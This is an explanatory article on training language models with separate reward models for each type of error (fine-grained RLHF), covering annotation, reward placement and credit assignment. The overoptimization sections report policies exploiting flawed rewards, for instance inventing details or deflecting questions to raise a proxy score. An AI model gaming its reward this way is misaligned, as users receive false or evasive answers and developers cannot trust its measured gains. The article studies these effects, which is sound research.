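# Training language models with a separate reward model for each type of error

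## From one overall score to several error detectors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Usually, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those judgements and gives each answer a single score for overall quality, called a holistic reward. The language model then trains to raise that score. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single score with scores from several component reward models, each of which scores only one type of error. One detects false statements, another irrelevant text, and a third missing information.

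### RLHF step by step

RLHF starts from a language model that can already answer questions to some extent, because its developers have trained it on a very large body of text and then, usually, on example answers that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a system that chooses actions. Here the policy is the language model, and its actions are tokens, the words and pieces of words that it generates one at a time.

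The developers sample several answers to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. In the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking breaks down into pairs with a winner and a loser, and the reward model r trains on the pairs until its scores fit them as well as possible under this rule:

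P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. A reward model trained on choices between two answers is called a preference reward model. Each pair in its training data records which answer was preferred, but not why.

Then the policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. What the algorithm maximizes is

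average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β is a constant that the developers choose. The whole second term is the KL penalty. It is included because the reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy's answers grow less like the ones the reward model was trained on. InstructGPT's developers applied the penalty at every token.

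Most RLHF work has used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this step. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a value model that estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The difference between the outcome and this estimate is called the advantage. PPO makes tokens more probable when their advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative, and it clips each update so that one batch of answers cannot move the policy far. The method takes a lot of memory. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models in memory at once: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model and the value model.

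Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a value model. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a version in which every token in an answer has the same advantage.

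Best-of-n sampling also uses a reward model, but it doesn't train the policy. The policy generates n answers, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. This is still optimization, because a larger n selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly.

### Overoptimization, proxy and gold

A reward model approximates human judgement, and a policy can raise its score without writing better answers. Researchers had often noticed this, but measuring it would have taken many human labels at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained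 a policy to raise a proxy's score. The gold model scored the same answers, but its scores did not affect the policy's training.

The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose with it for a while, levelled off and then fell. Training past that peak is overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple formulas fitted the gold reward R:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

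reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a represents the early gain, and b represents how quickly the gain declines. Under the best-of-n formula, the peak is at d = a/(2b), so halving b doubles how far a policy can usefully move. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000.

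Gao and colleagues found that a larger KL penalty made the gold reward settle earlier but did not change the gold reward at any given distance from the starting model. The penalty acted much like stopping the training early. They warn that this could depend on their settings, but if it holds more widely, a KL penalty limits the damage from a bad reward without improving the reward itself.

They offer two explanations for the gap between proxy and gold, and both matter for narrow rewards. One is noise. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus an independent error, then selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for lucky errors, and under simple assumptions the real share of any gain is

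Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

This kind of noise makes progress slower than it looks, but it cannot by itself make the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the other mechanism, in which the policy starts producing outputs for which the proxy's rules of thumb no longer work. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to favour length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after length has stopped helping.

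The design's inventors acknowledge that it measures only the distance between two reward models. The experiment does not test whether the gold model's labels match what people want.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used the same design with larger models: a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It found that, with M preference comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), so ten times as many comparisons justify moving the policy only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. The experiments covered best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of the policy's answers, so the law still needs to be tested under full reinforcement learning. Even so, it suggests that collecting more overall preferences is a slow way to reduce overoptimization. Changing the optimizer does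 not seem to solve the problem either, since the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds overoptimization in RLHF, in methods that train directly on preferences and in selection among finished answers.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined what policies do to earn the empty reward, which such curves do not show. In its experiments, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not backed by quality. It compared two equally accurate proxies, neither of which checked facts. One favoured confident specifics, and policies trained on it made up details about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of the test questions. The other favoured displays of diligence, and policies trained on it deflected factual questions 67% to 98% of the time. Both are cases of exploitation, behaviour that earns reward through a flaw or gap in the reward rather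 than through better answers. The two flaws led to nearly opposite behaviour, which the accuracy figures alone gave no reason to expect.

### One number for a mixed answer

If a reward model does not check facts, an obvious remedy is to add one that does. A more basic complaint about the single score applies even to a fairly good preference reward model.

Suppose someone asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, what metal its frame is made of and what event it was built for. The policy answers, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. Its frame is steel." The date is right, but the frame is wrought iron, and the answer leaves out the World's Fair. A preference reward model might score this answer −0.4. Standard RLHF assigns that score to the last token and zero to every earlier token, apart from the KL penalty. Under GRPO, the correct date and the incorrect metal then have the same advantage. PPO can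 do somewhat better because its value model may learn to predict a lower reward after a false sentence, but it must learn this from final scores alone. Both algorithms can still improve, since correct sentences should appear more often in high-scoring answers over thousands of examples. But this is slower than learning from errors that an annotator has marked directly.

The human comparisons behind the score are no easier to make. Suppose an annotator has to compare the answer with a second one: "The Eiffel Tower, with its frame of wrought iron, is among the most popular sights in Paris." Everything in the second answer is true, but it omits the date and the fair and adds something nobody asked for. One annotator will mark down the first answer for naming the wrong metal, and another will mark down the second for omitting the date. Whichever answer wins, the reward model receives only the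 preference and has to infer the reason.

Wu and colleagues found signs of this difficulty in their data. Their preference reward model picked the answer people preferred in 57.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Their reward model for missing information reached 70.9% on its own comparisons. Because these scores come from different tests, they don't show that the narrower model is better at judging overall quality, but they do suggest that it is easier to learn which answer leaves out less than which answer is better. Annotators also agreed with one another more on the specific errors than on the overall choice.

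### More error types, more frequent rewards

Fine-grained RLHF changes the holistic reward in two ways that are easy to confuse. It divides the reward by error type, and it gives rewards more often within an answer. A segment is the text that receives one reward, which can be part of a sentence, a sentence or the whole answer. A component's density is how often it gives a reward within one answer.

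Either change could be made without the other, as the Eiffel Tower answer shows. If the reward covered more error types but was no denser, the policy would receive a good mark for relevance and bad marks for factuality and completeness, all at the end. It would get a signal that something was false, but not which sentence. If the reward was denser but not divided by error type, the date sentence would earn a good overall mark and the metal sentence a poor one, with no indication of whether the fault was falsehood or, say, repetition. With both changes, the factuality reward is positive after the date and negative after the metal, and a negative completeness reward is given at the end because an omission has no specific location in the text. Density can therefore differ between components, as it does in the question-answering system that Wu and colleagues built.

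When a policy trained with several dense rewards beats one trained with a single holistic reward, the improvement could come from separating the error types, from the denser rewards, or from the different kind of label the annotators gave. The comparison alone cannot show which. Wu's team ran one experiment, on toxic language, that used a single error type and changed only the density. Their question-answering comparison with preference-based training changed all three at once.

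DeepMind had already divided the reward by type, without also making it denser. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a dialogue agent that could search the web and was trained on 23 rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Raters received one rule, tried to talk the agent into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. Raters again agreed more when the questions were specific. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.53 on whether an answer broke any of the specific harm rules and 0.37 on whether it was harmful in general.

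The classifier that learned from specific rules also detected violations better than a general safety classifier. Its area under the curve, the probability of ranking a random violation above a random harmless dialogue, was 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the general classifier. This comparison is somewhat uncertain because the test set held about 160 dialogues and the two classifiers differed in their training as well as in whether they received the rule.

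Sparrow used a single classifier for all its rules. The classifier read the dialogue together with the text of a rule and estimated the probability that the agent had broken it. Glaese and colleagues averaged the results over all the rules, added the scores of holistic preference reward models, and gave the policy the total at the end of its utterance. Wu and colleagues describe Sparrow as having separate models for different attributes, which is true of preferences and rules but not of the individual rules. Their own method, fine-grained RLHF, instead trains a separate model for each error type, drops the holistic preference score and gives rewards within the answer.

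Training on preferences alone made Sparrow break its rules more often, and adding the rule rewards reduced violations. But when raters tried to elicit harm in general instead of violations of a named rule, at least 19 of 566 dialogues contained harms that no specific rule covered.

A list of error types can have the same kind of gap, and a policy under optimization is likely to exploit it. There is still a reasonable case for narrow rewards. Specific questions produce cleaner labels, which reduce noise in the proxy, and a falsehood that an overall score would have let pass is now penalized. But each component reward model is itself a learned proxy with its own rules of thumb, and a fault that no component scores carries no penalty. Adding the rewards together also lets a gain on one component offset a loss on another. It is therefore unclear whether narrowing each reward removes exploitation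 or only moves it elsewhere.

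## Labelling errors and training one reward model for each type

A component reward model learns from its labels what counts as an error, so it won't penalise the kinds of error that the labels leave out. Wu and colleagues collected their labels in a dataset named QA-FEEDBACK, and some of their reward models' mistakes seem to come from the instructions they gave the annotators.

### The questions and the starting policy

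The questions come from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions that have more than one reading. One example is "Who was prime minister of Canada in 1920?", which is ambiguous because two men held the office that year. ASQA supplies a human-written answer to each question, averaging about 65 words, along with snippets of text that support it. Wu and colleagues matched each snippet to a full Wikipedia passage and put the passages into the prompt. The policy therefore has to find the answer in the passages instead of recalling it, and an annotator can check the result against the same text.

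The policy was T5-large, a Google language model with about 770 million parameters, which was small even for 2023. It first trained on human-written answers to 1,000 questions. It then answered 2,853 other training questions and 500 development questions once each, and annotators marked the errors in its answers. Another 948 questions made up the test set.

### What the annotators marked

The annotators were 15 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers chose them after reviewing about 70 attempts at a qualification task. In each answer, workers highlighted the shortest possible stretch of text containing each error and labelled it irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent with the passages, unverifiable from the passages, or incoherent.

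Wu and colleagues then merged the five labels into two error types, according to whether a person needs the passages to spot the error. One type, relevance errors, covers irrelevance, repetition and incoherence.

Conflicts with the passages and unverifiable claims formed the second type, factual errors. The third type, missing information, applies to the answer as a whole. Workers listed the passage sentences containing the missing information. Finally, they rewrote the answer with as few edits as possible to remove all the marked errors.

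A statement counts as a factual error if it doesn't match the passages, even if it is true, unless it is common sense. Relevant text either directly answers the question or gives "crucial" background. Background is crucial only if the human-written answer from ASQA, which the workers could see, also used it.

Each highlight could carry only one label, and irrelevance took priority. Suppose the policy adds this sentence to the Eiffel Tower answer: "Gustave Eiffel, who was born in Paris, also worked on the Statue of Liberty." Eiffel was born in Dijon, but the question wasn't about his life, so the worker marks the sentence irrelevant and the dataset doesn't record the factual error.

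The rule saves time because workers do not have to check facts that do not belong in the answer. But it also leaves factual errors in irrelevant text unlabelled. Relevance errors made up 76% of all highlighted spans and factual errors 24%. The 24% figure understates how often the policy made factual errors, because workers looked for them only in text they had not marked as irrelevant.

Workers also found 75% of the answers incomplete. Of the passage sentences they listed as missing, 31% contained an answer to the question, 42% contained major background information and 27% contained minor background information.

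### Agreement, time and pay

Two workers independently marked errors in the same 300 answers. They rarely highlighted exactly the same words, but they mostly agreed on whether a given stretch of text contained an error. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced exact spans with a segment chosen for each type of error. For relevance, the segment is a sub-sentence, which ends at a comma or semicolon, and the workers agreed on 83% of these. For facts, it is a sentence, and they agreed on 92%. In 85% of cases, they agreed on whether the whole answer was complete.

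These are raw percentages, so they include agreement by chance. Two workers who each called 75% of answers incomplete at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so 85% is less impressive than it looks. The 92% is also hard to interpret, because if both workers mark a sentence irrelevant, neither checks its facts, and they presumably count as agreeing that it has no factual error.

Larger segments make labels more consistent but less precise. Annotators who label whole sentences would mark "The tower, which opened in 1889, has a steel frame" as a factual error because the claim about the frame is wrong, even though the date is correct.

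Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes. Stating preferences between four answers to the same question, which meant comparing six pairs, also took about six minutes. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes. The error-marking and preference tasks each paid $1.50, plus $0.30 when there were three or more passages to read. Average pay was $1.65 per task, or $16.50 an hour, so one set of error labels for all 3,353 answers would cost roughly $5,500.

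Wu and colleagues conclude that error labels take no more effort to collect than preferences. That is true of the workers' time on this task, but it leaves out the effort of choosing error types and segments, which the researchers acknowledge must be repeated for each new task, and of writing instructions that workers can apply consistently.

### From highlighted spans to reward models

All three component reward models start from Longformer-base, a small language model designed for long inputs. Longformer is an encoder, which means it computes a representation of each token using the tokens on both sides of it, rather than generating text. A small added layer turns some of those representations into scores.

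The relevance model receives the question and the answer, with a separator token before each sub-sentence. At each separator, the added layer classifies the sub-sentence that follows as "error" or "no error". In training, the correct label is "error" if any highlighted relevance error overlaps the sub-sentence. The researchers first discarded highlights shorter than five words, which they judged to be mostly trivial or the work of overly strict annotators. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives +1 for each sub-sentence that the model classifies as "no error" and −1 otherwise, regardless of how confident the classifier is.

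The factuality model works in the same way on whole sentences, except that its input also includes the passages. A sentence with an irrelevant part and no highlighted factual error might be true or false, because the irrelevant part was not checked. The researchers excluded such sentences from the training loss to avoid teaching the model that unchecked claims are true. During reinforcement learning, however, the factuality model scores every sentence, including those of the kind excluded from its training loss.

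The exclusion could also introduce a bias. Training sentences with irrelevant material are kept only if they also contain a factual error, so they are all labelled "error". The model could therefore learn to treat irrelevance as a sign of falsehood, which would blur the separation between the two components. Wu and colleagues do not test for this.

Completeness needs a different method. Since three quarters of the answers were incomplete, a yes-or-no label would hardly distinguish a small omission from a large one. The completeness model instead gives the whole answer a single number and trains on pairs, with the loss

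L = −average of log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where x is the question with its passages, A is the answer that leaves out less, and B is the answer that leaves out more. This is the same rule that preference reward models use. If A scores one point higher than B, the loss for that pair is 0.31, and if A scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training therefore pushes the two scores apart in the right direction.

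The researchers produced these pairs with a program instead of asking workers to compare answers. For each answer that the workers had corrected, the program matched each sub-sentence to the passage sentence that shared the most words with it, which gave a list of the passage sentences that a complete answer draws on. It did the same for four new answers from the starting policy, then paired those answers and labelled the one missing less information as better. The researchers checked 50 of the matches by hand and found more than 90% correct, partly because the policy often copied from the passages.

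A pair's label depends only on what is missing from each answer. An answer that copies the needed sentences along with several useless ones can still win, so training does little to make the completeness model penalize padding, which is left to the relevance model.

### Accuracy and systematic mistakes

For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained a preference reward model with the same pairwise loss on the workers' overall choices. The results on the development set were:

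| Reward model | Segment | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Sub-sentence | 7,379 with an error, 8,059 without | 69.6% of sub-sentences |
| Factuality | Sentence | 1,600 with an error, 3,411 without | 77.8% of sentences |
| Completeness | Whole answer | 6,821 pairs | 70.9% of pairs |
| Preference | Whole answer | 14,981 pairs | 57.2% of pairs |

Only the last two figures are the same kind of measurement, the share of pairs in which the better answer scored higher. The preference model did worse than the completeness model despite having more than twice as many pairs, which suggests that a shortage of data was not its main problem. But the completeness model had an advantage besides its narrower question. A program ranked its pairs by counting matching sentences, and a model can learn one consistent rule more easily than the varying judgements of 15 people.

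In the training data, 68% of the sentences had no factual error. If the development set is similar, a classifier that always answered "no error" would reach about 68% accuracy, and the factuality model improves on that by ten points. The relevance model improves on its own baseline of about 52% by more than seventeen points.

Wu and colleagues also report F1 scores of 67.5 for the factuality classifier and 68.5 for the relevance classifier. F1 combines the share of errors a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Assuming again that the development set resembles the training data, the factuality model finds roughly 72% of the false sentences, and a little over a third of the sentences it flags are fine. The relevance model misses about three in ten errors, and about three in ten of its flags are wrong. These estimates may be slightly too favourable, because the researchers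 used the development set to choose which version of each model to keep.

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones because a policy can exploit them. The researchers looked for patterns in 20 sub-sentences on which the relevance model and the workers disagreed. All 20 contained background information, which sometimes only the workers had flagged as an error and sometimes only the model had. The model rarely flagged a direct answer.

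The labelling rule probably explains this. Whether background counted as relevant depended on whether the human-written answer had used it, but the relevance model isn't given that answer. It isn't given the passages either, because the researchers reasoned that people can spot irrelevance without them. The model has only the question and the policy's answer from which to predict what another writer thought worth including. More training data might not improve that prediction much.

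The factuality model made a different mistake, and in the 20 errors that the researchers read, the sentence had often heavily condensed or reworded the passages. So the factuality reward is more reliable for a policy that copies than for one that paraphrases, whether or not copying makes the answer better. The model did better on direct answers that contained an invented detail or a wrong name taken from a passage. These accounted for more than 80% of the factual errors that workers marked, and the model caught more than 80% of them.

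All of these figures describe answers from the starting policy. When Wu and colleagues compared their system with ChatGPT, they chose not to score ChatGPT's answers with their reward models, because models trained on T5-large's output might not work on text from a different source. A policy's output also drifts from its starting text during training.

### Error labels from language models

Wu and colleagues ended by asking whether a model such as GPT-4 could supply the labels instead of people. *FGAIF* (2024) applied their design, with AI feedback, to models that describe images. It trains a separate reward model for each of three types of error: objects that are not in the image, wrong attributes, and wrong relations between objects. Each reward model classifies every sub-sentence, as the relevance model does in QA-FEEDBACK. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues,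 2025), which deals with mathematics, keeps the error types separate but uses a single reward model. The model checks each step of a solution for mathematical errors and for inconsistency, then uses both results to estimate whether the step is correct.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports error rates for a language model whose error labels serve directly as rewards. The model, Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, judges long image descriptions written by the policy. It compares each description with a reference it wrote earlier for the same image, lists the concrete differences, and checks each one against the image, so the reference can also turn out to be wrong. It gives each error a type, such as a wrong count or an omitted detail, and a severity from 1 to 3. False claims rank as the most severe, followed by omissions and then matters of style.

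In one version, the reward is

R = 1 − E / (W × D)

where D is the number of differences, E is the sum of the severity weights of the policy's errors, and W is the largest severity weight. The default weights are 1, 1.25 and 1.6. If the judge finds ten differences and the policy has made two severe errors and one minor one, E is 4.2 and the reward is about 0.74. The policy receives it once, for the whole description. The method therefore separates errors by type when it collects them, but gives a reward no more often than a holistic score would.

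Three human experts checked about 300 of Gemini's labels and found 87% of them correct. This figure doesn't quite measure the reward's accuracy, because the labels came from the evaluation prompt, which compared the policy's description with one written by a person. In training, the prompt was different and the reference description came from Gemini. The experts also checked only the labels that Gemini had produced, so the 87% doesn't account for errors Gemini missed.

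There is some evidence that Gemini overlooked a fair number of errors. Without the human reference, it found 0.97 false claims per description instead of 1.52, and 0.44 missing facts instead of 0.80. The researchers also had GPT-5.2 count the errors in the same descriptions. With the reference available, the rank correlation between the two judges' counts was 0.537 for false claims and only 0.334 for missing facts, where 1 would mean that they ranked the descriptions identically. Judging omissions requires some idea of what should be included. QA-FEEDBACK's workers could consult the passages and a human-written answer, while an image contains a great many details that a description could mention.

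Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, measured how often an automatic labeller missed errors and raised false alarms. They used the labels to train detectors, not as rewards, but the labelling task is close to the factuality model's. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and marked each name, date or citation in an answer as supported or not. A person who labelled 50 of the same items agreed with Claude on 84%. In a larger test, the researchers planted 904 false details in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered details.

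The harm from those false alarms depends on how common errors are. If one detail in five is false, about 44% of the flagged details are correct. If a policy learns to make fewer errors, that share rises, and more of the penalty falls on true statements.

Language models can also mark too many or too few spans, depending on the task. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), models marked an average of 1.3 errors in each English-to-Japanese translation, while people marked 0.2. In Icelandic translations, models marked 1.9 and people marked 2.5. When the task was to mark propaganda techniques, people marked 14.2 spans per text, while the highest average among the three models was 8.0.

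The wording of the instructions causes part of the problem. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared two prompts for language-model judges. When the prompt asked about faithfulness, the judges often flagged answers that people considered factually correct. When it asked about factual correctness, their labels were closer to the human ones. A shortened version of the second prompt did no worse, so the gain came from the criterion and not from extra detail. In QA-FEEDBACK, a factual error is a statement that is unfaithful to the passages. A developer who wants to reward factual correctness would have to change that definition before replacing the workers with a model.

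Labelling more of an answer can make the labels less reliable. *Text2Grad* (2025) has a language model write a critique of an answer and mark the good and bad spans, then converts the marks into rewards for individual tokens. When the model reasoned about which spans mattered, it labelled about 30% of the tokens with 93% to 96% accuracy. Labelling 70% of them added noise from tokens that were stylistic or irrelevant to quality.

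A powerful judge with web search is too expensive to run on every answer during training, so *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to label examples once and then trains probes to imitate it. Probes are very small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. One pair of probes finds factual claims in the policy's text and estimates whether they are false. The policy then tries to repair each suspect claim by retracting or correcting it, and a separate probe scores each type of repair. This costs about one ninetieth as much per reward as asking Gemini. Because the probes learn from Gemini's labels, any consistent error in those labels can carry over into the reward.

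Training itself may make the labels less reliable. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, the two judges' counts of false claims correlated at 0.651 on descriptions from the model before reinforcement learning, but at about 0.45 on descriptions from the trained policies. The paper attributes the drop to training having removed the obvious errors and left subtler ones. The correlations cannot rule out that the policies had also learned to write in ways that suited the judge that rewarded them.

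## Placing each reward in the text

PPO needs a reward for every token, but the component reward models score sub-sentences, sentences and whole answers. Wu and colleagues therefore put each score on the last token of its segment. Every other token gets a reward of zero, apart from the KL penalty.

### The reward at each token

For the token aₜ at position t, the full reward is

rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ 1[t = Tₖⱼ] · wₖ · Rₖ(x, y, j) − β · log( P(aₜ | sₜ) / P₀(aₜ | sₜ) )

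The index k runs over the components (relevance, factuality and completeness), and j runs over the segments that component k divides the answer into. Rₖ(x, y, j) is component k's score for segment j of answer y to prompt x, and wₖ is the component's weight. Tₖⱼ is the position of the segment's last token. The term 1[t = Tₖⱼ] equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. When several segments end on the same token, their weighted scores add up.

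The part after the minus sign is the KL penalty. Here sₜ is the prompt and everything written before the token, and P(aₜ | sₜ) and P₀(aₜ | sₜ) are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting model give the token. In the question-answering experiment β was 0.3, so doubling a token's probability relative to the starting model lowers its reward by 0.3 × ln 2, or about 0.21, and halving it raises the reward by the same amount. Summed over each answer's tokens and averaged over the policy's own answers, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence, which is never negative.

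The published weights are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Suppose the policy answers the Eiffel Tower question with "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. Its frame is steel, and Paris has many bridges." The relevance model accepts the first two sub-sentences and rejects the remark about bridges. The factuality model accepts the first sentence and rejects the second. The completeness model gives the whole answer −0.5, because the World's Fair is missing. Without the KL penalty, the rewards are:

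| Token | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop after "1889" | +0.30 | +0.50 | | +0.80 |
| Comma after "steel" | +0.30 | | | +0.30 |
| Final full stop | −0.30 | −0.50 | −0.15 | −0.95 |
| Every other token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first reward after the false word "steel" is positive because the sub-sentence is relevant to the question, which asked about the metal. The penalty for the falsehood comes only at the end of the sentence. A sentence-level factuality reward identifies the sentence that contains the error but not the word, so the model has to learn which words to avoid from many examples during PPO training.

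In question answering, the policy finishes its answer before the reward models score any of it. Each reward model reads the whole answer, so the score of an early sentence can depend on later text. "Dense" describes where the rewards are placed in the text and doesn't mean that the policy gets feedback while writing.

### How a reward reaches earlier tokens

A reward on a full stop would be useless if it changed only the probability of the full stop. PPO passes it back to earlier tokens through the advantage, with a method called generalized advantage estimation:

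Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + …

δₜ = rₜ + γ·V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V is the value model's estimate of the reward still to come. δₜ measures how much better or worse things turned out at token t than the value model predicted. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and λ controls how strongly each δ affects earlier tokens. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a δ ten tokens later counts at 60% of its size and one forty tokens later at 13%. With λ = 0.99, the figures are 90% and 67%. The rest of the information can reach earlier tokens only through the value model, once it has learned which openings tend to end badly.

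The Eiffel Tower answer shows the effect. Assume each word and punctuation mark is one token, γ is 1, λ is 0.95, and the value model is untrained and predicts zero everywhere. The rewards in the table sum to +0.15, so a fair comparison is a single reward of +0.15 on the last token.

| Word | Advantage with the separate rewards | Advantage with +0.15 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| "1889" | +0.47 | +0.08 |
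| "steel" | −0.38 | +0.10 |
| "bridges" | −0.90 | +0.14 |

With the single reward, PPO makes all three words more probable, and the wrong metal gains slightly more than the correct date because the metal is nearer the end. With the separate rewards, the date becomes more probable and the other two words become less probable.

The difference arises because a token gets credit only for rewards on itself or on later tokens, since a word can't affect the text before it. "Steel" therefore gets no share of the +0.80 for the first sentence. Every token gets credit for a reward at the end of the text, so that reward can't separate them in this way.

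Some of the penalty still spreads to earlier words. About half of the final −0.95 reaches the word "1889", which is not an error. Sometimes this is useful, because an early sentence can lead the policy into a later mistake. Otherwise it is noise, which averages out over many answers once the value model has learned what usually follows. Lowering λ reduces the noise but makes PPO rely more on the value model. That reliance is less of a problem when the next reward is only a few tokens away, which may be why Wu and colleagues settled on λ = 0.95 for fine-grained rewards and 0.99 for holistic ones in both of their experiments.

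GRPO normally gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so dense rewards need a different rule. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, describes one. GRPO standardizes the rewards of all the steps, then gives each token the sum of the rewards for steps that end at or after it. Without standardization, "steel" would get 0.30 − 0.95 = −0.65, and "1889" would get the sum of all three rewards, +0.15. Credit again goes only backwards, but it doesn't shrink with distance.

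*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) adds a separate signal for each step of a formal proof to GRPO's whole-answer advantage and places it on the step's first token. Wu and colleagues could use the last token because PPO carries the reward back to earlier tokens. If an algorithm applies a signal only to the token where it is placed, the first token is better because it does more to determine the step.

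### Changing only the density

To test reward density by itself, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to reduce only one type of error, toxicity. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence-long prompts from the web that tend to produce toxic continuations from GPT-2. Each continuation could be up to 48 tokens long. The reward model was the Perspective API, a public classifier trained on millions of human-annotated examples, which rates text from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic).

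In the holistic version, the policy received 1 minus the toxicity score of its finished text. In the sentence-level version, the researchers scored the text after each sentence, and the reward was the score before that sentence minus the score after it. A sentence that raised the toxicity score from 0.05 to 0.60 therefore earned −0.55.

| Policy | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, no further training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
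| Holistic reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence reward | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The toxicity figure is the score of the most toxic of four continuations, averaged over the test prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, GPT-2 XL, and a lower figure usually means more fluent text. Results for the trained policies are averages over three training runs. The sentence reward cut toxicity by 58% and the holistic reward by 32%. The sentence reward also needed fewer training steps and left fluency almost unchanged. GeDi and DExperts, which steer GPT-2's word choices during generation, had toxicity scores of 0.154 and 0.136, but their perplexities were above 22.

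The two rewards might seem to ask for different things, but their totals are nearly the same. Let c₀ be the toxicity score before the first sentence and cⱼ the score after sentence j. For a text of n sentences, the sentence rewards add up to

(c₀ − c₁) + (c₁ − c₂) + … + (cₙ₋₁ − cₙ) = c₀ − cₙ = (1 − cₙ) − (1 − c₀)

When the sentence rewards are added together, every score between the first and the last cancels, leaving (1 − cₙ) − (1 − c₀). The term 1 − cₙ is the holistic reward, and 1 − c₀ does not depend on anything the policy writes. If the scores are 0, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.62, the sentence rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and −0.02. They sum to −0.62, which is 1 less than the holistic reward of 0.38. This difference is the same for every continuation of that prompt, so the sum and the holistic reward rank all continuations in the same order.

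Since the goal is the same, the sentence reward's advantage has to come from credit assignment, which is how training determines which tokens led to the reward. In this example, the holistic policy receives only a score of 0.38 for its whole text, while the sentence-reward policy receives −0.55 at the end of the second sentence.

The cancellation is exact only when γ is 1, and Wu and colleagues do not report the value they used. With a smaller γ, a toxic sentence would be penalized less the later it came. The choice of λ doesn't matter here, because it changes how PPO estimates the advantage, not the objective.

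The KL penalty is a bigger complication. The researchers searched the same range of settings for both rewards and chose a pair that gave similar perplexity, with β = 0.3 for the holistic policy and β = 0.1 for the sentence-level policy. They found that a higher β lowers perplexity and raises toxicity, so part of the gap in toxicity probably comes from the holistic policy's heavier penalty. But a lighter penalty would have raised the holistic policy's perplexity, which was already the higher of the two. The sentence-level reward gave a better trade-off between toxicity and fluency, although the size of the improvement is uncertain. Training both policies at several values of β and comparing their trade-off curves would have shown how large it is.

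The Perspective API also supplied the reward and the final toxicity scores, so the researchers measured the proxy and had no gold reward. They showed that a denser reward raises the proxy more efficiently, which is good only as long as the proxy can be trusted. The texts were also short, at 48 tokens or perhaps two or three sentences, so even the holistic reward was never far from the words that determined it. Density could matter more in an answer of several hundred words, but the researchers did not test that.

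The denser reward needed one API call per sentence instead of one per text. Training took about 22 hours on two A100 GPUs. In question answering, training with three component reward models took only about 1% longer than with the single preference reward model. Longformer is small compared with the policy and can score all the segments of an answer in one pass. A large language model as the judge would need much more compute, especially if it had to reread the text for every segment.

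### Sentence, segment and token rewards on newer models

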